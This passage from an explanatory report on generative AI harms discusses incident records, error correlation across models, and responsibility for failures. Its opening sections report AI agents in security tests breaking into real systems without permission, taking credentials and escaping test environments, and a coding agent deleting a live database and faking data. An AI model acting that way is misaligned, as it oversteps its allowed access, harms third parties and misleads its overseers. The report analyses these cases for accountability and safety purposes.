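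AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in public products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The result therefore doesn't show how often the public versions would behave the same way. When OpenAI retested its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, but a large effect is plausible.

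The frequencies are also hard to generalise. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Every run also began with an order to hack something, and few customers give such orders.

The test does show that these models' safety training wasn't enough by itself. A filter against hacking wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because deleting a database is an ordinary command. Replit's agent was a public product when it deleted one. Hugging Face was harmed by a model that no customer could use, so outsiders need to know about more than the safety of public products.

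### Attack or malfunction?

No human attacker was involved, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would have to human criminals, because OpenAI's models had exploited flaws in its systems and taken credentials. For OpenAI, the incident was a failure of its own models and controls. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

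NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover such a case, because it classifies attacks on AI systems and here the AI systems did the attacking. SEI's definition of an attack requires intent, but doesn't settle whether an AI agent can have it. OpenAI's agents chose a target, described the attack as out of scope and kept changing their methods until one worked. If that behavior counts as intent, they were attackers, but if intent requires a mind that can be held responsible for its actions, the incident was a very harmful malfunction rather than an attack.

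An incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) illustrates the difficulty. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the agent as having performed "unauthorized destructive actions". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) instead attributes that case to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A reader who compared the two entries might conclude that Replit's agent misbehaved and Anthropic's models merely broke down, although Opus 4.7 knowingly continued its attack on a real company. (The Replit entry also speaks of permanent data loss, which Lemkin's recovery of the data contradicts.)

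### Who counts as the actor?

One could record either the AI or the organisation that ran it as the actor. The table shows the record each choice would produce.

| Incident | AI that acted | Organisation that could have prevented it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database | Replit's coding agent | Replit | Keep the agent away from live data |
| Hugging Face | Two OpenAI models | OpenAI | Halt the tests after the early alerts |
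| Anthropic's evaluations | Four Claude models | Anthropic and Irregular | Check for internet access beforehand |
| AISI's exercise | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, and perhaps the developers through training | Restrict internet access and watch the runs live |

Recording the AI involved in each incident reveals patterns across organisations. Mythos 5 appears in two rows, and someone deciding whether to use it would want to know that. If only organisations were recorded, one incident would be listed under Anthropic and the other under AISI.

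The disadvantage is that blame can end with a model, which can't be fined or made to compensate a victim. Headlines about "rogue" agents also make the company look like a bystander, even when its staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue.

Recording the organisation puts responsibility on people who can change something. Employers can already be legally liable for what their employees do at work, sometimes even against orders. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, took a similar approach when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, an argument in which the agents' intentions hardly matter.

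No court has tested these claims. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also covers an episode on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent allegedly got out of its test environment again. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If each of the more than 80 incidents it alleges counted as one violation, that would be little more than $200,000 per defendant. The court order it wants against OpenAI would therefore probably matter more than the money.

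An entry that named only the organisation would lose important information too, because it wouldn't distinguish a company that ordered a break-in from one whose agents broke in unasked. It might also discourage disclosure. California says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. METR acknowledges that its own report could make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

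It is better to record both, and to separate what carried out the act from who should answer for it. Anthropic's incidents resemble a demolition crew sent to the wrong address. Whoever wrote down the address is responsible for that error, but a crew that finds a family living there and starts work anyway has also done something wrong. When the crew is an AI model, the second fault is a reason to retrain or withdraw the model, and its developer has to answer for that fault too.

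Outsiders can rarely tell the two faults apart, because the developer holds the transcripts. Anthropic's judgement that its failure was mainly operational suits the company, even if it is right. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

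## What goes wrong when many people depend on the same few models?

Investigators could reconstruct the break-in at Hugging Face from the agents' messages. Some harms leave no such record, because nothing goes visibly wrong in any single conversation. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model, one flaw in it could lead all ten to reject the same candidate. Each rejection may look reasonable, and only someone who compares all ten will see the flaw.

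### Ten screeners or one

If ten screeners each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten reject a given good candidate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs, the probability is one in ten.

A test of any one screener would find the same 10% error rate in both situations, and candidates are wrongly rejected once on average in both. If the ten screeners are independent, about 65% of candidates are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all pass at least one screener. If the screeners share a model, 10% of candidates are wrongly rejected by all ten and the rest by none.

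*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used software from pymetrics that scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. The pymetrics models were classifiers, not generative AI, but any shared model could have the same effect.

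On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If each application had faced that risk independently, only about 0.016% of people would have been rejected ten times out of ten. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because positions differ and some people apply for jobs that don't suit them. In a more careful simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

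Some of the models served several companies, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could hurt a person's applications to several employers. The data don't show which rejections were wrong.

### Different models, same mistakes

Employers could buy different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

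| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

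Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If people who miss a question pick the tempting option 70% of the time and the other two 15% each, two strangers who both miss it will agree 53.5% of the time. Some of the 60% agreement may therefore come from the questions and not from anything the models have in common. A candidate whom ten models reject for the same tempting reason is harmed just as much either way, but if the agreement comes from the questions, training the models on different data might not reduce it.

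### Using one model to check another

A clinic might ask a second chatbot to check the first one's advice about two medicines. If each is wrong 8% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this kind of independence with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models correctly chose the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, both of the clinic's chatbots would be wrong in about 5% of cases, and the second would miss roughly six in ten of the first one's errors. The figure may be different for medical questions, but the clinic shouldn't assume that its chatbots make errors independently.

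Developers face the same problem when they use one model to grade others. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrates stronger ones.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

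n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, r was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6.

The table compares Kohli's panel with its best member on three collections of reasoning tasks. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

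| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits?) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Kohli also counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed. But unanimity was clearly a weaker signal than it seems, since the nine models were still wrong on 9% of the MNLI items where they all agreed.

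Panels of models can become more independent without becoming much more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, but its accuracy on the main test rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies had reached 93.3% by themselves. Adding a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions.

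### Does a shared model cost people jobs?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. Once the top candidate has taken a job, the next employer hires the runner-up.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits for applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. But when each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. The firms did worse because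 they missed more of the people whom human raters had scored highest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical study of a similar market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

These results concern totals, and the same flaw can still exclude one person in every job search. With many different algorithms, somebody still goes without a job, but it is less likely to be the same person each time. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. It doesn't apply when a shared chatbot gives a thousand patients false advice about two medicines, because no other patient gets better advice as a result.

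### Better stories, less variety

An assistant can improve each user's work and still make everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers who didn't know who had received help rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely they were to be published. The least creative writers gained most. But stories in both assisted groups were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories.

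Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies and found the same trade-off. AI assistance raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. The diversity figure comes from only six experiments in four studies, and their results varied widely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT-aided ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of people's own ideas.

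Whether less variety is a loss depends on the purpose. Letters to the tax office don't need to vary, but a toy company that wants one excellent idea from 20 designers needs variety. If each designer independently has a 5% chance of finding one, the company has a 64% chance of getting at least one. If an assistant raises each designer's chance to 8% but gives them all the same idea, the company's chance is only 8%. Real assistants don't give everyone the same idea, so the actual loss would be smaller.

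The stage at which people use the assistant also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had people write metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when a model suggested them, but there was no detectable increase in similarity when people thought of their own and used the model only to explain them. The explanations did drift towards a common style. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when the model supplied the ideas. Readers rated metaphors higher when AI had supplied the idea, so individual writers have a reason to choose the method that reduces variety.

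Some evidence points the other way. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people saw AI ideas scattered among human ones before suggesting new uses for an object. Their ideas became more varied and no less creative, perhaps because the model's ideas added to the human examples instead of replacing them. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that mixed groups of people and AI agents reached good solutions faster than groups of only people or only agents.

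How to measure the similarity between models is also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The criticism of the original comparison applies less to the writing experiments, which compared people doing the same task with and without AI.

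### Dependence on a few providers

On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours. OpenAI blamed a new monitoring service that had overwhelmed the software managing its servers. Every business that relied on those services lost them at once. Switching to a competitor may not work if everyone else does the same. When ChatGPT went down on June 4, 2024, Claude and Perplexity failed too, and TechCrunch suggested that people switching from ChatGPT might have overloaded them.

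A provider can also withdraw access on purpose. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool company, had to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 let researchers measure the effects of a sudden withdrawal. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. People had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, so a withdrawal today might be more disruptive.

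McGraw expects control of training data to deepen this dependence. He told Farrow that he was writing about "data feudalism" with Dan Geer, a security expert who had warned in 2003 about the world's dependence on Microsoft software. The first developers collected text from an open web. Companies then began to restrict access to their data and keep what they had collected to themselves, so newcomers can't obtain what the first developers used. McGraw told Decipher that "you can't build your own model because you don't have access to the data".

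That claim is too strong, since Common Crawl is still public and Kim and colleagues counted over 2,000 models on one leaderboard. But many of those models are adaptations of a few large ones, and a public archive doesn't include a company's search logs or private messages. Farrow suggested that keeping new material out of training sets might also limit recursive pollution, and McGraw agreed that this could be good.

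So far, models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes, even when the companies have separate private data. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. More providers would protect customers from an outage, but perhaps not from shared errors.

### Skills, electricity and water

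People lose skills slowly, but researchers can measure the loss by taking the assistant away. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that allowed no help. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, they could attribute the difference to the chatbot.

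We know less about experienced workers over several years. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI system and in 22.4% afterwards. That system wasn't generative AI, and other changes may explain the drop. Even a modest loss of skill would be serious if it affected a whole profession, because nobody could take over during an outage.

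Electricity use is easy to measure, but generative AI's share is hard to determine because companies rarely publish a separate figure for it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. That total includes video streaming, storage and ordinary business software.

Google (2025) reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. A billion such prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.02% of the data-centre total. This doesn't show that generative AI uses little electricity, because the total depends on the mean prompt, not the median, and a few long agent runs or videos can use far more than a typical question. Google's figures also leave out model training and the water that power stations consume.

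A data centre may use a tiny share of a country's water and still strain a dry town's supply. Residents would need to know how much water it draws from local sources in the driest months and how much of its computing runs generative models, but they can't work out either from the average water use per prompt.

### When a shared model is safer

A correction to a shared model can spread as quickly as an error. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, users didn't have to fix anything themselves. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many.

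The pymetrics data partly support them. Across all applications, every racial group passed the usual American test for discrimination, which requires a group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. A single vendor's records made this discovery possible, but independent researchers first had to obtain them and look beyond the average.

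Ten clinics that share a chatbot could benefit in the same way. If each fault causes 50 wrong answers before someone traces it and the maker corrects it, the shared chatbot will give 50 wrong answers, while ten different chatbots with ten different faults would give 500. Sharing is therefore safer when users notice errors, report them to a maker who fixes them promptly, and can undo the damage.

A shared fault is more dangerous when the first failure is irreversible, when everyone needs the same backup at once, or when the error harms the same person repeatedly. Errors may also be harder to notice if no other system gives a different answer. The clinics would be worst off with ten different chatbots that all had the same fault, because patients would get the same false advice everywhere and each of the ten makers would have to correct the fault.

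## How often does each kind of failure appear in incident records?

In one set of 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, 40% involved malicious use, 4% involved prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and more than half involved neither. These shares can differ greatly from how often each kind of failure happens, because public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of cases that somebody noticed and wrote about. If ten clinics' chatbots all gave the same false advice about two medicines, a journalist might write about one of them, or about none.

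### How two researchers coded 499 incidents

Li and colleagues drew the 499 cases from two public collections whose entries are submitted and reviewed by people. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a community project. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents in it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The AIAAIC repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. They filtered the combined entries by hand and kept those in which generative AI was at fault.

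Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. For every incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and all the failure modes that applied. Their scheme has 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in four groups: design (112 incidents), development and evaluation (118), release (9) and use (301). The table gives the eleven most common failure modes, with shares calculated from the counts.

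| Failure mode | What it covers | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses the system to harm others | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic data collection and use | Developers take data indiscriminately, often without consent | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | Someone uses AI where others expected human work | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | The system presents a false claim as fact | 56 | 11% |
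| Failure to comply with contextual norms | The output isn't what users expect, such as gibberish | 36 | 7% |
| Poor-quality training data | The data are biased, lopsided or full of errors | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use | Someone uses AI for professional work and doesn't check the output properly | 23 | 5% |
| Weakness against adversarial prompting | A prompt designed to make the system misbehave succeeds | 19 | 4% |
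| Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or causes a new problem | 13 | 3% |
| Contested use | People disagree about whether anyone used AI | 7 | 1% |
| Unanticipated use | The developer didn't foresee a plausible use | 6 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can have several codes. When a lawyer submits an invented case, for example, the researchers record both a hallucination and improper use. Li and colleagues say that harm often involves two or more failures, and that preventing one of them might have prevented the harm. Their counts give this only limited support, because the 14 failure modes received 557 codes in total, so if every incident has at least one, no more than 58 incidents can have two or more. But the coders were looking for whatever contributed most directly to the harm, so they may have left out more distant causes.

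At least 282 of the 499 incidents involved neither malicious use nor adversarial prompting, and the number is higher if any incident involved both. Some of these incidents were deliberate, as when a student secretly has a chatbot write an essay or a company collects people's data without asking. But none of them required an attack on an AI system, so a list of attacks would miss them.

Improper use here covers only tasks that require professional training or must meet industry standards, and only when the user fails to check the result. A clinic that offers patients an untested chatbot might not qualify, so the 5% probably understates how many reported incidents involve a system doing a job nobody had tested it for.

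When a report didn't say whether anyone had come to harm, Li and colleagues' coders assumed the worst. In one case a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded this as if the decision had been wrong and had seriously harmed her. By contrast, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose, counts only harm that the source material reports, including harm alleged in a lawsuit, and its coders must back each label with a word-for-word passage. Li and colleagues' rule is reasonable for finding out what can go wrong, but it means that some of the harms they counted may never have happened.

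The preprint and published conference version of Li and colleagues' paper give the same counts of failure modes, but the preprint describes most incidents as "caused by" use-related issues, and the published version as "associated with" use-related failures. The published version also adds a warning that incident reports make it difficult to establish causes. That is an improvement, because a news story can show that a chatbot invented a legal case without showing why the lawyer didn't check it.

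### Malicious use without an attack

Most of the malicious use involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. Fraudsters imitated company executives, political operatives faked statements by their opponents, and people made pornographic images of women and girls without their knowledge. In many such cases the tool works as its maker designed it. Someone who clones a voice to defraud a company may use the same product in the same way as someone who clones one to narrate an audiobook. The fraudster doesn't have to poison data or get around restrictions, so a more robust model wouldn't stop him.

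Often users have no restrictions to get around. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a set of fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A user can run such a model on a private computer, where the developer cannot refuse a request or close an account.

The 4% figure for adversarial prompting is probably too low. A news story about a fake image usually describes what the image showed and whom it hurt, because the journalist cannot know what its maker typed. Some of the 198 malicious cases may therefore have begun with an undiscovered jailbreak. But even if 50 of them did, adversarial prompting would appear in no more than 14% of all incidents.

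*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 191 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024, collected partly by hand and partly with software that scans social media, blogs and news sites. It leaves out accidents such as hallucinations. The paper separates tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as impersonating a real person, running fake social media accounts or forging evidence, from tactics that compromise the system itself, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. Nearly nine in ten cases involved only the first kind.

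The contrast is even sharper without the researchers who attack models in order to find their weaknesses. Marchal and colleagues cross-tabulated tactics and goals, and a case could involve more than one tactic. Their table adds up as follows:

| Goal | Exploits the system's capabilities | Compromises the system |
|---|---|---|
| Research or testing | 9 | 28 |
| Anything else | 210 | 2 |

The two real-world compromises, Nightshade and FreedomGPT, don't look much like crimes. Nightshade lets artists make invisible changes to their pictures to damage any model that trains on them without permission. FreedomGPT is a chatbot that its makers offered without the usual restrictions.

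Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and other attacks may be happening without publicity, so the two cases found are a minimum. Their data also end in March 2024, when few people had given a language model access to a mailbox or a company's files. A successful prompt injection can do far more damage now. Still, if attacks on models had been the usual route to harm in 2023, a search of this kind would probably have found more than two.

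Some of the recorded misuse is hard to call malicious. Campaign staff produced flattering images of their own candidate, and activists recreated the voices of dead shooting victims to ask Congress for action on guns. About a fifth of the recorded tactics were used to make money, often through large numbers of cheaply produced articles and books. People who publish these want advertising revenue and may not wish anyone harm. Although this material is recorded as misuse, it can also be a source of recursive pollution.

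### Who is harmed?

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had neither built the system nor chosen to use it. The largest category of harm, with 178 codes, was loss of autonomy, mainly impersonation (108) and loss of control over one's own work or likeness (69). In all but one case, it affected people or organisations that weren't using the system. Political and economic harms (106) affected society as a whole, also with one exception. Only harm to reputation tended to affect users and developers, as when a court reprimands a lawyer for false citations.

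Hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm to users, while malicious use and undisclosed use were more often associated with harm to other people. Testing a model's accuracy therefore mostly protects its users and does little for someone like a teenager whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her.

Li and colleagues conclude that the people who benefit from generative AI bear little of the risk. Their data fit this conclusion but may undercount harm to users. A person who appears in a deepfake usually finds out and complains, but a patient who falls ill after bad advice may never connect the illness with the chatbot, and a worker who relied on a wrong answer may prefer to keep quiet.

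An earlier study found nearly the reverse. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) examined 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Most of the harm in that study wasn't malicious either. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which produces things that people can use against others. They cite a study of speech generators that also found that most harm fell on third parties.

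This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in method. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it themselves. The results also depend heavily on what counts as interacting with a system. If a shop's camera mistakes a customer for a thief, one coder might say the customer interacted with the system and another that only the shop did. To test the explanation, the same people would have to code incidents involving generative and older systems by the same rules.

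### Counts without a denominator

The number of incidents in a database is the number of harmful cases multiplied by the share that somebody reports. Li and colleagues counted 108 impersonations and 56 hallucinations. If one harmful impersonation in 1,000 reached a database, but only one harmful hallucination in a million did, there would have been 108,000 harmful impersonations and 56 million harmful hallucinations, reversing the ranking. These reporting shares are invented, but nobody knows the real ones.

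Even if the true number of harmful cases were known, calculating a rate would require the number of times people used the systems, which companies rarely publish in enough detail. Anthropic's figure of six break-ins in 141,006 test runs is unusual in having a denominator, but it comes from tests of hacking skill, not everyday use.

Counts also depend on how thoroughly someone searches. At the end of 2025, Charlotin's database of invented material in court held more than twelve times as many cases as Li and colleagues had counted for hallucinations of every kind. Charlotin's cases are mostly more recent, which explains part of the gap, but he also searches court decisions, most of which never make the news.

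Li and colleagues expect incident records to over-report striking cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfakes of famous people. Faults in how developers collect data or build safeguards are probably under-reported, since companies have little reason to publish them. Employees' use of chatbots against their employer's rules is probably under-reported too, because the employees want to hide it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, likewise found that AI developers and users report too little.

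Slow harms rarely appear, because both databases record single events and AIAAIC even defines an incident as sudden. Among the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues coded two environmental harms, one case of overreliance, one of addiction and one job loss. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, uses harms to workers to examine the limits of incident trackers as evidence for policy. They illustrate these limits well. A minister who relied on the counts would conclude that generative AI puts almost nobody out of work, but when an employer hires three fewer trainees a year, there is no incident for a journalist to report.

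Recursive pollution is harder still to record, because few users would notice that a new model no longer mentions a rare side effect. The closest failure mode is poor-quality training data, with 25 incidents, but that category also covers social bias. Harms from shared models are also hard to record, because each case may look fine on its own.

The categories also become outdated quickly. None of the 14 failure modes describes an agent that exceeds its instructions or a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user. The coders would have had to classify an agent's deletion of a database under a broad heading such as "failure to comply with contextual norms".

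### Are incidents becoming more common?

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But volunteers keep adding older cases. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found 265 incidents listed for 2024 in mid-2025, which would make the rise only 37%. The total for 2025 will probably grow too, so the true increase may be closer to 55%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns about these revisions.

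The OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the system finds incidents and hazards in international news, using a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Its total can therefore rise because AI is doing more harm or because newspapers are covering AI more.

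AI use is growing too. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 22%. More people would still have been harmed, which matters to a hospital or court that has to deal with them. A buyer who wants to know whether the systems have become safer would need the rate of incidents per use.

The mix of incidents is more informative than the total. In TIME, Booth (2026) reports a steady rise in both deepfake scams and delusions induced by chatbots. Unlike a scam, a delusion can develop without a criminal, in a long conversation between a vulnerable person and a product that is working normally. The AIID relies on media reports, so part of that rise may reflect journalists' new interest in the subject.

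### What people expect to go wrong

Users see many failures that never reach a database, so their expectations are a useful comparison. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many drawn from real incidents, that covered 12 of the 14 failure modes. Each participant was given one scenario. Some read only the situation, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and suggested what might go wrong. Others also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was.

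When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. They rarely mentioned malicious use or problematic data collection, the two most common failure modes in the incident records. It seems likely that people think first of failures they have run into themselves, while journalists write about failures that have a victim and make a good story.

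The survey's design skewed the answers in the same direction. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves using the technology to commit a crime. Participants were also unusually familiar with generative AI, as 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew study. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and some may have avoided it for that reason.

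Judgements of likelihood were closer to the incident records. Participants tended to rate failures in how people use AI as more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays thought it very likely, while only one person said the same about a chatbot that answers in gibberish. (Each version of a scenario went to only about 20 people.)

The survey also shows how hard it is to label failures. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the 24 scenarios, four to each scenario. For three scenarios, at least half of those four disagreed with the intended label even after reading the researchers' reasons for it. In one of these, Waso insists that no African country begins with the letter K. The researchers call this a failure of commonsense reasoning, but it could equally be called a hallucination. In the incident study, two cases are labelled as failures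 of commonsense reasoning and 56 as hallucinations, so small differences in how coders read a definition could change the counts considerably.

Participants considered physical injury less likely than other harms, and it is also rare in the incident records. Li and colleagues coded only nine physical harms, including five deaths. One participant, shown the scenario about the nut allergy, had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't do so for this friend, because "It could be life and death." If many people are this careful, their caution partly explains the low number of injuries, which could rise as they come to trust the systems more.

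## What do the existing risk catalogues include?

Li and colleagues' list of failure modes is one of several catalogues that cover much more than attacks. The others range in length from four risks to 1,725 entries, mainly because their makers had different purposes and counted different things.

### Lists made for different jobs

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote a guide for companies and public authorities considering generative AI. In it, Alt and colleagues sort 28 risks by origin. Nine arise from proper use, seven from misuse (malicious use without an attack on the model) and twelve from attacks. Each risk has a name, a short description and, where needed, notes on text, image and video models. A table matches the risks with 20 countermeasures.

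The BSI considered the relevant risks before using a language model to help translate the guide into English. Confidentiality wasn't a concern because the guide was going to be public, but the model could invent content, so people proofread the translation. The BSI intends organisations to use the list in the same way, by working out which entries apply to a given task.

Version 2.0, from January 2025, added image and video generators. The previous version also had 28 risks, but not the same 28. The BSI merged out-of-date answers into "Lack of Output Quality" and the tendency to mistake text for an instruction into "Incorrect Response to Inputs". It also added two kinds of poisoning. As a result, entries on proper use fell from eleven to nine, and entries on attacks rose from ten to twelve. These changes mostly reflect rearranged headings rather than less concern about ordinary use.

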